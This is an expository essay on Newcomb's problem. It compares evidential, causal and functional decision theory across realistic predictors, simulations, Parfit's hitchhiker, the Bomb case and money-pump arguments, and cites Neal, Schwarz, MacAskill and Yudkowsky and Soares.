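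Collecting the statistics is harder, because people may choose differently with real money than they say they would in a hypothetical case. Neal's predictor therefore has to test a sample of people with real boxes and lie to them about its record, perhaps by bribing others to pose as earlier participants. If their choices don't support the accuracy it claimed, it claims a lower accuracy to a new sample, and repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. After that it can tell people the truth. Neal thinks nobody is likely to do this, for practical, ethical and financial reasons, but these are ordinary difficulties.

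Neal discusses a similar experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran in 1992. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had studied their answers to dozens of earlier questions and had predicted whether they would take one box or two. Supposedly, 92 per cent of one-boxers had found the larger prize, compared with 17 per cent of two-boxers. Of the 40 people, 65 per cent took one box. Neal doesn't count this as a genuine Newcomb problem, partly because the program did not exist and only about a dollar was at stake. However, Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, since the rule was tested on the same 40 people whose data suggested it, but they make Neal's predictor more believable.

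Whether EDT and CDT still disagree depends on what the decider knows about the method. If she knows her own category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it, she is in the same position as Cassandra's student, and both theories recommend taking both boxes. The theories still disagree if she doesn't know her category, which is plausible if the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants. They can also disagree if she knows her category but has no idea how its members choose, because her own choice is then evidence about theirs.

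### Neal's argument for taking both boxes

Neal argues for two-boxing in these ordinary cases by starting from the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that the smoker should smoke, and changing the story in steps.

He first supposes that the lesion affects how people reason instead of what they want. Everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, but people with the lesion tend to follow a decision rule, such as CDT, that leads them to smoke, while people without it tend to follow one that leads them to abstain. The smoker has no craving to notice beforehand, so her decision is evidence that she will get cancer. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway. He compares her to someone who notices that people he considers rational get cancer more often than people he considers irrational. It would be strange for that person to try to avoid cancer by choosing irrationally.

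Neal next considers an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, based on what most of the population would do. Suppose the deciders know that 80 per cent of the population would make the same choice, but not which choice. A decider who considers herself typical and began with no view about which choice the majority favours should be 80 per cent confident that her own choice matches it. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. But the opaque box is either full for everyone or empty for everyone, so in any population each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than each one-boxer.

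The last method is to forecast an individual's choice from the categories she belongs to. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, which church they attend and which books they have read. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The decider doesn't know which of these it uses, or how they are connected with her reasoning. Neal thinks that if she did know, it would be clear that she should take both boxes, just as it is clear that the smoker should smoke. Because this holds whatever the connections are, she should also take both boxes without knowing them. He suspects that people miss this because there are too many possible connections to picture.

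### A test for a gene

Evidential decision theorists can reject Neal's last inference, for a reason that is easiest to see when the predictor relies on a single trait. The philosopher John Pollock described a predictor that checks which of two variants of a gene a person has, one typical of one-boxers and the other of two-boxers. Suppose the decider can pay $500 to take the same genetic test before she chooses. Once she has the result, she knows whether the million is in the box, and she should take both boxes either way. Pollock concluded that she should save the $500 and take both boxes without the test.

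The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replied in 2014 that the test changes the problem. Her choice is evidence about the box before the test but not after it, so the rational act can change. He thought that assuming otherwise would beg the question against EDT.

Neal answers with the lesion that affects reasoning. He thinks EDT would recommend that the smoker pay a small sum to find out whether she has it, and then smoke whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. In Pollock's case, EDT seems to recommend refusing the test even if it is free. If R is 0.9, EDT values taking one box without the test at $900,000. If the two variants are equally common, and wanting the test is not a sign of either, it values taking a free test and then both boxes at only $501,000. Refusing free information about where the money is is odd, though it follows from Ahmed's view that the test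 changes the problem.

### Judging people and remembering what they did

A predictor might also rely on its impression of the decider. In the replies to *Is Omega Impossible?*, a LessWrong post, one commenter imagines that Omega asks people what they will do and believes them. Omega could do better than chance, since some people are honest, but the right response would be to lie and take both boxes. Another commenter considers a forecast based on things the decider has written online. If she knows that her writings suggest she will take one box, she is free to take both. This commenter proposes testing such cases by whether the predictor's model resembles her closely enough to produce the same decision as she does, whatever she decides.

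A person's own past choice might pass this test. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems* (EDC, ch. 4), Wolfgang Schwarz describes an experimenter who gives the decider a pill that stops her forming memories for a few minutes. He tells her that she took the same pill and faced the same boxes yesterday, and that he has filled today's opaque box only if she took one box then. Schwarz thinks many people could become more than 80 per cent confident that this was true, especially after watching actors go through the routine. He adds that the experimenter need not be able to predict her choice, because she only has to believe that someone has.

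CDT recommends taking both boxes if she is sure that she has already made the earlier choice. But if the experimenter tells her the same story on both days, she can't tell whether it is the first day or the second, and a choice on the first day affects what she will find on the second. A causal decision theorist would therefore have a reason to take one box.

### Simulating the decider

The same uncertainty arises if the predictor works by simulation. Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), points out that people can base their choice on anything, such as whether the name of a childhood friend has an even number of letters. He infers that a reliable predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of the person. The decider then can't rule out that she is the copy, and if she is, her choice causally affects what the predictor does.

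Neal reaches a similar conclusion by asking what near-perfect accuracy would require. A decision might depend on whether a memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. He argues that a predictor that is right 99.99 per cent of the time would have to simulate the decider's brain and the room around her. He also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together rather than on what they are made of. If this is right, the simulated decider is conscious and can't tell that she is simulated. Writers who stipulate that the predictor's models have no experiences are trying to exclude this possibility. Neal thinks that if an accurate simulation could lack consciousness, the decider would know she was not the simulation and should take both boxes.

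If she doesn't know which she is, there are four possibilities. The table shows what the real person receives in each.

| | She is real; the simulation took one box | She is real; the simulation took both | She is the simulation; the real person takes one box | She is the simulation; the real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

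Two-boxing no longer dominates. It gains $1,000 if she is real but loses the real person $1,000,000 if she is the simulation. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation, and assume that she wants the real person to be rich in either case. According to CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is:

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = s × M − (1 − s) × K

Neal sets s at one half, which makes one-boxing better by $499,500. The advantage is positive whenever s exceeds K/(M + K), or about 0.001, so even a slight suspicion that she is the simulation is enough to favour one-boxing. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses the same way of reconciling CDT with one-boxing, which is the policy a decider would choose before the prediction. One-boxing is also better under EDT, by $999,000 × R. This is more than the CDT figure when R is close to 1, because under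 EDT her choice is also evidence that her counterpart will choose the same.

Neal admits that this may no longer be Newcomb's problem. The decider is meant to know that the predictor filled the boxes before she chose, and she can't know this if she might be the simulation. He concludes that if her uncertainty breaks the rules, a valid Newcomb problem with near-perfect accuracy is impossible, and if it doesn't, EDT and CDT both recommend taking one box. Either way, he argues, the appeal of one-boxing when R is close to 1 is no evidence for EDT over CDT.

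This argument depends on simulation being the only way to predict with near-perfect accuracy. A commenter on *Is Omega Impossible?* was confident he could predict from Eliezer Yudkowsky's public writings that Yudkowsky would take one box. A predictor that faced only people with firm, published views might be right nearly every time without simulating anyone. But such people could usually work out the prediction themselves, so they would learn little from their choice about what the box contains. Neal's conclusion therefore seems right for cases where EDT and CDT disagree.

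It is uncertain whether anyone could build such a simulation. Under current quantum theory, an unknown physical state cannot be copied exactly, so a perfect simulation of a person is impossible. A rougher one might be enough, but Neal expects that some people would often choose differently from their simulations. He notes that a predictor could exactly copy an AI system running on a digital computer, along with its artificial surroundings. He treats this as a separate problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

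If one simulation is unreliable, the predictor could run several, say three, and go by the majority. Suppose the decider can choose at random, and each simulation has the same odds as she does but may choose differently. Neal calculates that she should then take one box with a probability of about 0.99983. If only one simulation takes both boxes, the majority still takes one, so a tiny chance of two-boxing barely affects the prediction and occasionally earns the real person an extra $1,000. The expected gain is only eight cents, but it disproves the idea that the real and simulated deciders must count as one person making one choice.

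### A scale of predictors

FDT's advice also varies with the predictor, because it recommends one-boxing only if the forecast depends on the decider's own decision procedure. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor goes by nationality alone. A Scot's nationality doesn't depend on how he reasons, so FDT recommends that he take both boxes, and he will probably find the million as well. If other Scots realise this, the statistics will change and the predictor will need a new basis for its forecasts.

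A perceptive human judge is harder to classify. The decider would like to be disposed to take one box only if the judge can detect that disposition, and both boxes otherwise. She can rarely convey a disposition that subtle, so she should usually take both. If the predictor is good enough to simulate her, the simulation's choice is her own, and she should take one box. But if she can tell whether she is in the simulation, her best plan is to take one box when simulated and both when real, which pays $1,001,000.

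Neal and a defender of FDT would therefore agree about group statistics and undetectable conscious simulations, but disagree about a simulation without experiences. Neal's decider would know that she was real and take both boxes, whereas FDT would still recommend taking one, because the simulation runs her procedure whether or not it is conscious.

### Perfect accuracy

Neal leaves perfect predictors aside because he doesn't see how one could exist or how a decider could be certain she was facing one. People disagree about whether perfection matters. Leslie reports that many would take both boxes if there were the slightest chance of error, while others would take one box even if the predictor had been wrong 15 per cent of the time. Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that it is irrational to let the answer depend on whether the predictor is infallible, and that the temptation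 to do so is a cognitive illusion. The expected values support him. According to EDT, one-boxing is worth $999,900 and two-boxing $1,100 if the predictor's reliability, R, is 0.9999, compared with $1,000,000 and $1,000 if R is 1. CDT recommends both boxes in either case.

However, perfection makes it harder to ask "What if I chose otherwise?" Suppose the decider is about to take one box and the million is in it. If she imagines taking both while holding the contents fixed, she gets $1,001,000, but then the forecast is wrong, which is impossible with a perfect predictor. If she holds the predictor's perfection fixed instead, she has to imagine that the box would have been empty, although nothing she does now can empty it. With a predictor that errs once in 10,000 times, she can hold the contents fixed and imagine that this is one of the errors.

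*against newcomb* (2025) quotes the philosopher Terence Horgan, who expressed the conflict as two arguments about what is in the decider's power. The two-boxer holds the contents of the box fixed. She reasons that either she can get $1,001,000 with both boxes and $1,000,000 with one, or she can get $1,000 with both and nothing with one, so taking both is better in each case. The one-boxer holds fixed that the forecast is right. She reasons that she has no power to falsify it, so she can get only $1,000 with both boxes or $1,000,000 with one.

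### Parfit's hitchhiker

In some problems, a perfect predictor makes such questions contradictory. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and takes her to town only if he predicts she will pay him when they arrive. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, by Chris Leong, assigns a loss of 1,000,000 to being left in the desert and a loss of 50 to paying. Once the hitchhiker is in town, she gains nothing by paying, but if the driver predicts perfectly, hitchhikers who wouldn't pay never get there.

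To judge whether it is rational never to pay, we might ask what a hitchhiker with this policy would do in town. If the driver predicts perfectly, she can't be in town, so the question assumes a contradiction. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so we could prove both that she pays and that she doesn't. The driver has the same problem, because he has to predict what she would do in a situation that his accuracy makes impossible.

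A tiny error rate removes the contradiction. Leong imagines that the driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000, gives anyone a lift if the number is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. If he draws 120, we can still imagine that he had drawn 1, in which case a hitchhiker who never pays would have reached town and kept her money. Leong points out that treating a perfect driver as if he had this small error rate may be misleading, because an agent may want to act differently with a perfect predictor than with one that is almost perfect.

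Leong's solution is to ask how the hitchhiker would respond to an input, not what she would do in a situation. We can treat her as a rule that maps a series of observations to an act. One possible series is the terms of the problem, then the sight of the desert, then the sight of the town. If the driver is perfect, only someone who pays will ever observe this series. But the driver can still work out how the rule of someone who never pays would respond to it, just as one can work out what a calculator would display for a sum that nobody will ever enter. The response is not to pay, so he leaves her in the desert. On this definition, a perfect driver always computes the response correctly, and nobody has to imagine an impossible situation.

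Leong later realised that updateless decision theory (UDT), which assesses whole rules for turning observations into acts, already uses a similar technique. He thinks his version makes clear that such rules cover even observations the agent could never make without contradiction. He doesn't claim to have solved the general problem of reasoning about impossibilities, such as what would follow if a digit of pi were different.

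### Transparent boxes

A different difficulty arises if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The decider can see whether the million is there before she chooses, so the forecast can influence her choice. Neal reports that supporters of EDT and CDT widely agree that she should take both boxes, though Yudkowsky and Soares would take one. A decider could follow any of four rules:

| Decider's rule | What she does if the box is full (forecast: one-boxing) | What she does if the box is empty (forecast: two-boxing) | Forecasts that would be right |
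|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | takes one | takes one | one-boxing |
| Always take both | takes both | takes both | two-boxing |
| Take one if full, both if empty | takes one | takes both | either |
| Take both if full, one if empty | takes both | takes one | neither |

The contrary decider in the last row makes every forecast false. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box and she takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and she takes one. The predictor will be wrong even if it knows her rule completely. Leong's solution doesn't help, because the decider's response to each input is already well defined. No predictor can be perfect in this game if contrary deciders may play.

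The predictor can avoid this problem by forecasting only what the contrary decider would do if she saw the million. She would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the million out. She then sees the empty box, takes only that one and gets nothing. The forecast is correct, but it concerns a situation that never arose. In the standard problem, the opaque box hides the forecast, so she can act against it only if she works it out in some other way.

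### Ideal deciders and ideal predictors

Decision theorists often idealise the decider too, but an ideal decider and an ideal predictor are hard to combine. Perfectly rational deciders would all choose alike, so a predictor could be right every time without examining anybody. EDT would also lack a probability it needs, because no one would ever choose the other act and so there would be no record of what the predictor does when someone chooses it.

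Suppose the rational choice were to take one box. A decider who knew this, and knew that the predictor relied only on her being rational, could infer that the million was in the box. She would learn nothing more about the box from her choice, so even EDT would recommend taking both, and one-boxing would not be the rational choice. Two-boxing avoids this problem, since a decider who infers that the box is empty still does best to take both. This gives little support to CDT over EDT, because both theories now recommend two-boxing.

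The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT by assuming that agents are perfectly rational. He argued that a common cause, such as a lesion, can affect what rational people believe and want, but not which decision rule they follow. Once a rational person knows her own beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Neal replies that this requires everyone to have solved decision theory without a mistake. Whichever side is right about Newcomb's problem, many intelligent people have been wrong about it for decades. He thinks much of the predictor's skill would lie in telling how different people will reason.

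### Objections that the problem is impossible

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, held that no conceivable situation satisfies everything the story is meant to include. He also thought it "idle" to ask what the decider should do if her character already determines her choice, though he softened this for cases where the connection is looser. Neal replies that a predictor can meet the conditions by using group statistics, without special powers. His deciders are free in the everyday sense, which doesn't require their choices to be uncaused. But Mackie had a highly accurate predictor in mind, and Neal thinks that such a predictor would have to use simulation, which may break the rules. The two may therefore agree about the near-perfect version.

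In 2014 Ahmed objected to a version of the problem in which the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, calling it a science-fictional situation that no real person ever has faced or will face. Neal concedes that probably nobody will build his facility, so Ahmed may be right that nobody will face the problem. But Neal replies that the facility is easy to imagine without adding anything fantastic, and that this is enough to make it worth asking what a person should do there.

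Some critics argue that the problem's description is itself flawed. Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that the set-up generates a regress that leaves the problem ill-formed. *against newcomb* argues that the decider can't know that the forecast will match her act unless she knows both. This seems mistaken, because a good track record can support the belief that two things match without revealing either. Someone can know that two clocks agree, for example, without knowing what time they show. The post addresses this kind of reply by arguing that any law connecting the forecast with the act either settles the outcome of her deliberation, leaving her nothing to decide, or leaves the outcome open, giving her no reason to expect a match. Neal's statistics suggest another possibility. They would describe how people chose after deliberating, and such a tendency can be informative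 without settling what any one person will do.

Philosophers compare some real-life choices, such as whether to vote, to Newcomb's problem. José Luis Bermúdez (2018) accepts that people face these choices but denies that they are Newcomb problems. According to Gallow, Bermúdez thinks that in realistic cases the decider can learn everything relevant about the prediction before she acts. Her act then gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT agrees with CDT. Bermúdez also holds that the decider must know her own probabilities and utilities, because she is supposed to be able to recognise the dilemma herself. Schwarz rejects this kind of requirement. Decision theory requires her to choose the best act given her beliefs and desires, and she could do so without knowing what they are.

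Bermúdez challenged his opponents to describe a case fully and explain how a rational decider could have the probabilities the case requires. Neal accepts the challenge by describing deciders who don't know which category they belong to, or don't know how its members choose. They learn how they will reason only by finishing their reasoning.

This answer is weakest on what real people know about themselves. A decider who thinks of a seemingly clever and unusual argument for two-boxing may doubt that statistics about other people apply to her. Neal calculates that when the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7, deciders who see only slight differences between the categories should estimate its accuracy at close to that figure. But in one example, a decider who knows that she belongs to a small category, and who expects the two categories to behave differently, should give the predictor only a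 29 per cent chance of being right if she takes both boxes. The predictor can reduce such effects by keeping its categories secret, but Neal accepts that only experiment could show whether the predictor would succeed with actual people.

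## Whether the predictor measures rationality or rewards irrationality

One-boxers often defend their choice by pointing out that they win more. If a good predictor plays the game with thousands of people, most one-boxers get $1,000,000 and most two-boxers get $1,000. Philosophers call this challenge to two-boxers "Why ain'cha rich?" It assumes that the predictor's payments measure how rationally people choose, which causal decision theorists deny.

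### The argument from winnings

The argument has four premises:

1. One-boxers win far more on average than two-boxers.
2. The decider knows this before she chooses.
3. She wants only to win as much money as she can.
4. If someone knows that one of her options gives a higher average return than another, in terms of what she wants, it is irrational for her to choose the other.

It follows that two-boxing is irrational and that CDT is wrong to recommend it. The first three premises are part of the story, so a causal theorist has to reject the last one.

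Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the people he expects to be irrational, then irrational people will get rich, which doesn't make them any less irrational. Lewis developed this argument in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Two-boxers never turned down a million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. They got $1,000, the most they could get. One-boxers got $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000.

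Gibbard and Harper supported their reply with a variation in which people see what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the thousand as well. Of a million people, ten thousand find the million in the box, and all but a hundred of those leave the thousand. Some explain that they wouldn't be millionaires if they were the sort of person who took the thousand. EDT and CDT both recommend taking it, since the person can already see the million. Evidential theorists must therefore accept that nearly all the millionaires in this case chose irrationally.

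### Whose winnings to compare

In 2008 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a case in which followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT. The Yankees win 90 per cent of their baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a reliable predictor tells the bettor whether she will win her bet. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. A follower of EDT therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A follower of CDT reasons that her bet can't affect the game, backs the Yankees every time and gains an average of 70 cents.

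Ahmed and Huw Price replied in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (2012) that the example is subtly incoherent and averages over the wrong set of bets. A bettor who has just heard that she will win should look at bets made after hearing the same thing. Among those, bets on the Red Sox earn twice as much. The causal bettor gets richer overall because she hears good news more often.

On this view, the decider should compare the winnings of people who had the same evidence as she does. This also deals with Gibbard and Harper's millionaires, because among people who can see the million, those who also take the thousand are $1,000 richer. In the ordinary problem nobody can see into the opaque box, so all the deciders belong in one group, where the one-boxers do better.

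Causal theorists sort people more finely, by what is in their opaque box. Whether that box is full or empty, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers with the same contents. The two sides agree about what everyone won but disagree about whether to group people by a fact that none of them knew or could change. This is the original dispute between EDT and CDT in another form. Lewis thought the argument ended in a standoff.

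### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that philosophers reached this standoff because they considered only two theories. EDT does well in Newcomb's problem and badly in the smoking lesion problem, and CDT does the reverse. The agent who would do best takes one box and also smokes, although Gibbard and Harper held that a rational agent has to treat the two problems alike.

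The two problems differ even by the standards of CDT. A causal theorist who could bind herself to take one box before the predictor examines her would do so, because this would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She would not bind herself to give up smoking, because giving it up would do nothing for her health. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an agent following CDT would rewrite its source code to avoid using CDT in Newcomb's problem, but would still take both boxes if it had not done so in time. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the correct theory of rational choice would advise people to stop following it.

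FDT recommends one-boxing without any such preparation. CDT and FDT both tell the decider to imagine changing one thing, work out what else changes with it, and hold everything else fixed. They differ in what she changes:

CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V, given do(Act = a))

FDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V, given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the value of the outcome, P is the decider's credences, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. The operator "do" sets a variable to a chosen value and updates only the things that depend on it. That variable is her physical act in CDT, while in FDT it is the output of her decision procedure, considered as a mathematical function. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses graphs of the same kind to compare the two theories with EDT.

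Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, both will display 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, though neither influences the other. They say each display *subjunctively depends* on the same function. If a predictor has an accurate model of the decider, its forecast and her choice likewise depend on the same procedure, so when she imagines that procedure choosing both boxes, she also imagines a different forecast. Her expected winnings from each act are then the same as under EDT. The lesion doesn't compute anything about her decision, so she holds it fixed and smokes.

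### Fair tests

Anyone can design a test that favours a particular decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. The rule would usually work badly, but its followers would get rich if a predictor paid everyone who used it and punished everyone else. Their wealth would be no reason to adopt the rule, and causal theorists can likewise argue that one-boxers' winnings are no reason to one-box.

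Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a fair test may base its payoffs on what people choose or are predicted to choose, but not on how they reach the choice. One can check whether a test is fair by changing a person's reasons while keeping her choice the same. In the alphabetical test, someone who picks the same option for a different reason loses the prize. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT, a follower of FDT and someone who avoids transparent boxes out of superstition all get the million, if the predictor foresees their choices. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the predictor punishes two-boxers, whatever their reasons. Nozick's penalty for tossing a coin is unfair by this rule.

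A predictor that goes by nationality alone fails this test, because an English one-boxer finds the opaque box empty. Scots' winnings therefore don't show that they reason well. High accuracy isn't enough to make Newcomb's problem fair, because the predictor must also be right about people whose choices are unusual for their group.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018), a critical review, Schwarz objects that the rule is less neutral than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does at least as well as its rivals whenever the outcome depends only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour in the problem at hand. Schwarz asks what kind of dependence they mean. The answer decides which outcomes count as the decider's own doing:

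| Kind of dependence | Does the million depend on her choice? | Does the smoker's health depend on hers? | Theory that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | yes | yes | EDT |
| Causal | no | no | CDT |
| Subjunctive | yes | no | FDT |

A causal theorist can therefore accept the rule and still call Newcomb's problem unfair, because what she wins depends partly on the contents of a box she can no longer affect. The rule excludes the alphabetical test, which nobody thought was a good test, but we can't use the rule to decide between the three theories without first assuming an answer to the question they disagree about.

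### The Bomb case

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) presents a case in which FDT seems to give terrible advice. The decider must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100. Left is free, but she can see that it contains a live bomb, which will kill her if she takes that box. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take Right on seeing a bomb in Left. If it had predicted that she would take Left, it would have put no bomb there. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* gives the predictor's failure rate as one in a trillion trillion, and adds that the decider is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

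CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, and FDT recommends taking Left. To see why, let D be the cost of dying, in dollars, and let e be the error rate, 10⁻²⁴. Consider the two policies before the predictor has made its forecast:

Expected cost of taking Left if there is a bomb = e × D

Expected cost of taking Right if there is a bomb = (1 − e) × $100

Someone with the first policy almost never sees a bomb, because the predictor predicts she will take Left and leaves that box empty. Someone with the second policy nearly always sees a bomb and pays. The first policy has the lower expected cost unless D is more than about 10²⁶ dollars. If she values her life at $10 million, the first policy's expected cost is far less than a trillionth of a cent.

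However, the decider in the story has already seen the bomb. She now loses D if she takes Left and $100 if she takes Right. MacAskill holds that someone who knows what each option will bring should choose the one with the best outcome. FDT violates this principle by recommending Left, which is far worse for her than Right.

A commenter on the post *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* suggested taking Left unless there is evidence of a bomb. This doesn't help, because the predictor forecasts what the decider would do if she saw a bomb. Under this policy she would take Right, so the predictor puts the bomb in Left and she has to pay $100. She can expect to avoid paying only if she would take Left even with the bomb in front of her.

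### Judging a policy and judging an act

The case seems less strange if the predictor is an extortionist. Suppose a criminal can lock a company's data and demand $100 to release it, and does so only to companies he expects to pay. He will usually leave a company alone if it never pays, but if he misjudges it, it will lose its data. Refusing to pay is the better policy before any attack, but paying is the better act after one, provided nobody else will learn of it. Both claims can be true, and anyone who denies that paying could be rational has to explain why the company should still follow its policy after it has failed to prevent an attack.

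Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by how well its followers do in life. They argue that everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They think it would be odd if the correct theory of rationality were a different one, whose textbooks parents had to hide from their children. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* replies that a theory of rational choice is about which decisions are sensible to make, not which dispositions would be useful to have.

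Schwarz shows that the comparison of winnings depends on when one starts counting. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay $1 to avoid ruin do much better than those who refuse. But over a whole life, people known to refuse may do better, because fewer blackmailers approach them. Schwarz prefers to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better than selfish followers of FDT by that measure, though he admits that he can't prove it is the right one.

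He also points out that a person can get the benefits of refusing blackmail by having different ends. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse even if she follows CDT, and blackmailers who know this will avoid her. Her success is not evidence that she uses a better rule for choosing means, so a comparison of decision theories by their results has to give their followers the same ends.

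Even agents with the same ends and the same theory can disagree about a policy once they know their own position. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) imagines 1,000 selfish agents with identical decision procedures and serial numbers from 1 to 1,000. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone does, everybody who didn't volunteer gets $1 million, and volunteers get nothing. The best policy is for one particular agent, say number 7, to volunteer. This policy is worth just under $999,000 (0.999 × $1,000,000 − 0.001 × $1) to an agent who hasn't yet seen its number, but −$1 to an agent who knows it is number 7.

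Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects whole policies, under which agent number 7 volunteers. According to loops, a version that selects single acts would probably have every agent refuse, as CDT does, leaving them all with nothing. But an agent that already knew it was number 7 would have no selfish reason to start following the policy-based version. The policy is best on average over the positions the agent might have occupied, and number 7 knows which one it occupies.

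Schwarz has another case in which following FDT may not benefit the agent even on average. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. One commenter objected that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor reasoned this way, since the first had no such reason to have a child. Schwarz replied that he had meant the father's choice to be only a probable guide to the son's.

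### Impossible suppositions

All these verdicts assume that FDT gives definite advice, which several critics deny. To apply the theory, the decider has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, which is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Philosophers call a conditional that begins with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that even the theory's supporters admit they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

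Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction. For example, they show that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving an absurdity. Schwarz argues that FDT can't use this kind of reasoning, because every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing implies that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars. The decider needs a way to accept the first conclusion and reject the second.

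Yudkowsky and Soares call this difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They argue that people already reason about mathematical claims that may turn out to be false, and that an agent following FDT needs to consider only a narrow range of questions, such as how a forecast would change if the agent's procedure had a different output. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2026), disagrees in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*. She considers a formal theory, such as standard arithmetic, that can prove what any program outputs if the program halts. Adding the assumption that such a program has a different output makes the theory inconsistent. Taylor concludes that the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist, so FDT cannot be adequately formalised. She addresses only the 2017 proposal, not related theories such as updateless decision theory.

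Leong's solution for perfect predictors doesn't answer her. It involves calculating how a fixed rule would respond to an input it never receives, whereas FDT requires working out what would be true if the rule gave a different response to the same input.

This difficulty arises even in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's model is unlikely to be an exact copy of the decider. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether a slightly different procedure would also have chosen two boxes if the decider's had. MacAskill makes a related point with a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. He thinks that whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on how one interprets the sign.

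Defenders of FDT can answer this last example without any theory of impossible worlds. One pragmatic version of FDT treats two processes as equivalent if relabelling their inputs and outputs can make them behave alike, as swapping the signs does for the two calculators. An agent using this version starts with CDT's recommendation. It then looks for a process in the world that matches its own decision-making, checks that the match is real, and departs from CDT only if it can gain by doing so. A predictor that simulates the agent provides such a match, but a test for a gene does not.

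This makes FDT easier to apply, but also less definite. Finding a match may take any amount of ingenuity, and an agent that fails to find one falls back on CDT, so two agents in the same situation can receive different advice. In thought experiments, someone has usually noticed the match already and written it into the story. The pragmatic version also gives the same advice in Bomb. Its defenders accept that the decider may die, because the policy almost always saves $100.

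### A bet that causal theorists lose

Two-boxers can excuse their small winnings by saying that the million was never available to them. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which this excuse is harder to use. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

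The seller can't have predicted that the buyer would take both, so at least one box contains $3. The buyer's credences that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a half or more. By CDT's method, the value of buying that box is at least:

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

CDT recommends buying it. But whichever box she buys, there is only a 25 per cent chance that the seller failed to foresee this and filled it. Her average result is:

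0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT uses the second calculation and recommends keeping the dollar. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* discusses a money pump of this kind and attributes the mistake to a "causal delusion" that the game has positive expected value.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then extend the case over two days. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that she will follow CDT on Tuesday, so she forecasts that purchase as she would any other future event and expects to lose 25 cents on average. She therefore pays the 20 cents and loses money for certain, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

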